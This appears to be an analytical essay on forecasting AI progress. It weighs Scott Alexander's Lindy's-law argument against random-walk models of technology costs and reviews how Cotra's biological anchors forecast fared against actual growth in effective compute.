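Models of compute and feedback depend on quantities that outsiders can't measure well, such as how quickly research gets harder. A forecaster who distrusts all of these models still needs a default. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed one in May 2026. He accepts the sceptics' slogan that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but points out that it doesn't help predict when. For a trend whose causes are completely unknown, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

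### From geysers to 22%

Alexander imagines walking past two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other 10 minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt within the hour, because arriving in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait would be a remarkable coincidence.

This becomes a formula if the visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point in the wait. Let T be the time since the last eruption and f the fraction of the whole wait that has passed. The whole wait is then T/f, and it lasts at least s longer if f is no more than T/(T + s). Since f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1,

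chance of lasting at least s longer = T/(T + s)

The second geyser has a 10/70, or 14%, chance of staying quiet for another hour, so it has an 86% chance of erupting in that time. The first has about a one in 900 million chance of erupting in the next hour.

For AI, Alexander dates the trend from 2019, the usual start date for the "scaling era", when developers began to get most of their progress from larger training runs. The trend was seven years old when he wrote, so the chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

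The formula describes a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. For an exponent a, the chance of lasting at least s longer is (T/(T + s))^a, and a higher exponent makes long lifetimes rarer.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. With an exponent of 1, seven years is the median, so half of such trends end sooner. The mean is infinite because a few trends last so long that they outweigh all the others. For the mean to be seven years, the exponent must be 2. The median then falls to 2.9 years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

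### The exponent and the start date

The answer also depends on when the trend began. The next table gives the chance that it ends within two years, for three start dates and three exponents:

| Start of the trend | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 2019 | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 29% | 50% | 75% |

There is some reason to choose each start date. The largest training runs began growing faster around 2010, and capability began growing faster in 2024. Alexander concedes that people choose 2019 more or less arbitrarily, and he asks what a Pareto distribution would even mean for AI.

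His own rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. METR's time horizons and the ECI both changed slope in 2024, so the current growth rate was about two years old, and under Lindy's law it was as likely as not to change again within two years. The earlier start dates suit a looser claim, that AI will keep improving quickly at one rate or another. Lindy's law also doesn't distinguish between a slowdown and a speed-up. The change in 2024 was a speed-up, and a 22% chance that the trend ends includes the chance of another one, as well as the chance of a slowdown or plateau.

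This argument gives little support to long extrapolations. If the exponent is 1, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 41% chance of lasting another 10 years and a 26% chance of lasting another 20. The argument is more useful as a reply to someone who is sure that progress is about to stop than as support for extending the trend to the 2040s.

### Whether old trends are safer

Under the Pareto distribution, a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it gets older. With an exponent of 1, the yearly risk is about one in seven after seven years and one in 14 after 14 years. Nobody has shown that growth trends behave this way. A test would need a list of trends chosen without regard to how long they lasted, including the short ones that nobody bothered to plot. Also, unlike the visitor who comes across the geyser at a random moment, people start to ask how long a trend will last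 once it has become important, which may be late in its life.

If the risk of ending stays at one in seven a year however old the trend is, the chance that it ends within two years is 25%, close to Alexander's figure. But the chance that it survives 20 years is only 6%, compared with 26% under Alexander's assumption.

The risk that a trend will end can also rise with its age, if growth uses up something finite. If the number of people who have been infected in an epidemic has doubled every week for seven weeks, Lindy's law suggests that it will go on doubling for about another seven. But if a tenth of the population has already been infected, the doubling can't last more than about three more weeks, because by then everyone would have been.

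Alexander agrees that it is better to understand the process than to rely on Lindy's law, and he gives epidemics as an example. He thinks forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and have almost no idea why more compute keeps producing more capable models. This suggests applying Lindy's law only to the parts that nobody understands. Growth from longer training runs, or from a rising share of the world's chips, has to stop no matter how long it has lasted, and forecasters can estimate when. They have no similar way to calculate when researchers will run out of better training methods.

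He puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level. He says they should either state their model of AI progress and explain where other models go wrong, or admit that they are treating AI as a black box and accept Lindy's law. This is a fair demand of anyone who relies on the slogan about sigmoids, but a sceptic can meet it with a partial model, such as a calculation of when companies will run out of money.

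### The next source of progress

People who extrapolate trends often reply that forecasts based on known causes tend to predict a slowdown, even in a field that has replaced its methods many times, because an analyst can list the sources of progress that are running out but can't list methods that nobody has invented yet.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* shows how this can happen. The essay lists five constraints on AI (compute, algorithms, data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world) and concludes that growth will soon become logistic. On data, it supposes that developers already train on a tenth of all books and the internet. If each equal step in performance takes ten times as much data, the remaining nine-tenths provide only one more step. The arithmetic is sound, but developers then made further progress through reinforcement learning. Readers had objected that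 better algorithms had to be possible, because people learn from far less text than AI models do. The essay's author admitted that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the five.

The essay also claims that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth, which is true only if nothing can substitute for the constrained input. Its prediction that AI would do best where a computer can simulate the whole problem, as in chess, and would be slow to gain knowledge that requires real-world experiments has held up better. METR's recent results, which show fast progress on checkable tasks but poor performance on research judgement, fit that pattern reasonably well.

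Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level but misses abilities that don't exist yet. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's important capabilities did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify, and deep learning soon proved them wrong.

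For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil bases his estimate on the human brain. He supposes that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's will take between 10^30 operations, his upper limit for what researchers have used so far, and 10^45, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. If every order of magnitude is equally likely and total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, researchers will cover three of the 15 orders, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true chance is higher because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. Like Lindy's law, this calculation starts from ignorance, but it spreads the uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute rather than years.

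A new source of progress may still arrive too late to continue the trend. If researchers find a new method ten years after the old one runs out, growth will be slow for those ten years. Spain's long expansion, for example, ended in the financial crisis, and anyone who had projected its earlier GDP growth over the next ten years was badly wrong.

### When forecasters expect the bend

The solar power and birth-rate forecasts that Alexander collected share one mistake. Each new forecast showed the trend bending immediately, although the forecasters had no evidence that it had reached its limit.

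Aircraft speed did level off, but known limits on engines and budgets gave a reason to expect it. Solar forecasters had no comparable reason to think demand for panels was about to run out. The three cases therefore support a narrower rule than "trust the trend": anyone who forecasts levelling off should say what will cause it and when.

Premature forecasts of a plateau are also easy to collect. If a trend lasts 14 years, someone who predicts another year of growth every year will be right 13 times and wrong once, while someone who always predicts that the trend is about to end will have the opposite record. But if the believer in the trend instead predicts five more years of growth each time, the forecasts made in the last five years will all be wrong, which is more than a third of the total. A good record at short range is therefore weak evidence that longer forecasts will be accurate.

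### Technology costs as random walks

Farmer and Lafond offer a more systematic record. For each past year, they predicted the later costs of 53 technologies using only the data available at the time, then compared the predictions with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

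Here μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average rate of the last m years. A shock permanently shifts the path of a random walk, whereas a forecaster who fits a straight line expects the cost to return to that line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

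Permanent shocks accumulate, so the errors grow with distance. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five years of data, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years, 30 for ten and 100 for 20. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error is proportional to the square root of the sum, so it is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one.

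The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back (τ = m). Beyond that, most of the error comes from not knowing the growth rate. This leads to much the same caution as Lindy's law, without assuming anything about how long trends last. For a five-year forecast, a two-year record, like the one since capability growth sped up in 2024, gives about twice the expected squared error of a seven-year record.

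The actual errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, as the formula predicts, though the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good years tended to follow good years, and bad years bad ones, and the formula fitted well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this. Using more past data improved the forecasts, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. That is evidence that growth rates persist, because old data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had changed often. Progress was slightly slower than predicted at long range, but the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

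The uncertainty remains wide even with decades of data. Solar module prices fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, and at that rate they would be about 82% lower by 2030. But the method still gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The test makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would have been for a real forecaster. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. Most of the remaining costs also fell by 10% a year or less, far more slowly than AI has been changing, and the technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. Errors in AI forecasts could therefore be larger than this record suggests.

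Knowing production, one of the causes of falling costs, did not improve the forecasts much. Lafond and colleagues found that when the time trend predicted too low a cost for a technology, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount, even though they had given it the true production figures.

### A forecast built from constant rates

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s extended several trends at once, as some earlier forecasts had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec compared how many operations per second computers and the brain perform. In 1988 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

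Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy published her biological anchors model in 2020. As Epoch AI explains, it treats compute as the main bottleneck. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up world economic growth. She combined six guesses, which drew on quantities such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the computation performed over the course of evolution. Then she estimated when a developer could afford that much, using rates set out by Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*:

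| Quantity | Cotra's assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32× |
| Spending on the largest run, 2025–2040 | doubles every 2 years | 1.41× |
| Algorithmic progress | halves the compute needed every 2–3.5 years | 1.22–1.41× |

In Cotra's forecast, effective compute grows 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year from 2025, when she expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, so once it reached that level it would grow only as fast as the economy. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she changed to 2040 in 2022.

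*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's review of the model, finds that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. Her 3.6-fold is higher than the rate in the table, perhaps because she assumed spending would rise steeply before 2025. She was fairly close on spending and the price of compute but left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

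If transformative AI needed a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would provide it in 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would provide it in 12. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens the 22 years to 13, so this rate accounts for most of the difference.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a goal that nobody has reached. Later research found that algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found, so her adjustment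 went in the wrong direction. The newer rate, a threefold yearly fall in the cost of developing a model, comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That rate is also uncertain and could change too.

Forecasters who expected the trends to flatten did worse on some of the same inputs. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), predicted several of these quantities. The median superforecaster forecast was that the largest training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, with an implied doubling time of 8.4 years after that. A more expensive run had already taken place by 2023. Hadshar calculates that putting the superforecasters' rates into Cotra's model moves the median date from 2050 to about 2090. Cotra's figure for 2025 may have been too high, since Epoch AI's estimate for the most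 expensive run as of 2023 was still less than a tenth of it. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the compute needed for image recognition halving every 1.6 years.

Better estimates of growth rates don't settle when transformative AI will arrive, because nobody can check how much compute it needs until someone builds it. Alexander thinks Cotra's guesses about that amount have held up well so far. He cites John Crox's 2025 recalculation of Tom Davidson's model, a later one in the same tradition as Cotra's. The recalculation moved the model's forecast from the early 2040s to 2030. Only about half of that change came from faster growth in effective compute. The rest came from a more debatable judgement about how much AI research the AI systems of 2024 could already automate.

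Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research objected early on that Cotra used single fixed values for rates such as algorithmic progress, instead of distributions that change over time. If algorithmic efficiency could grow by anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, algorithms could be anywhere from 14 to 59,000 times as efficient after ten years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.
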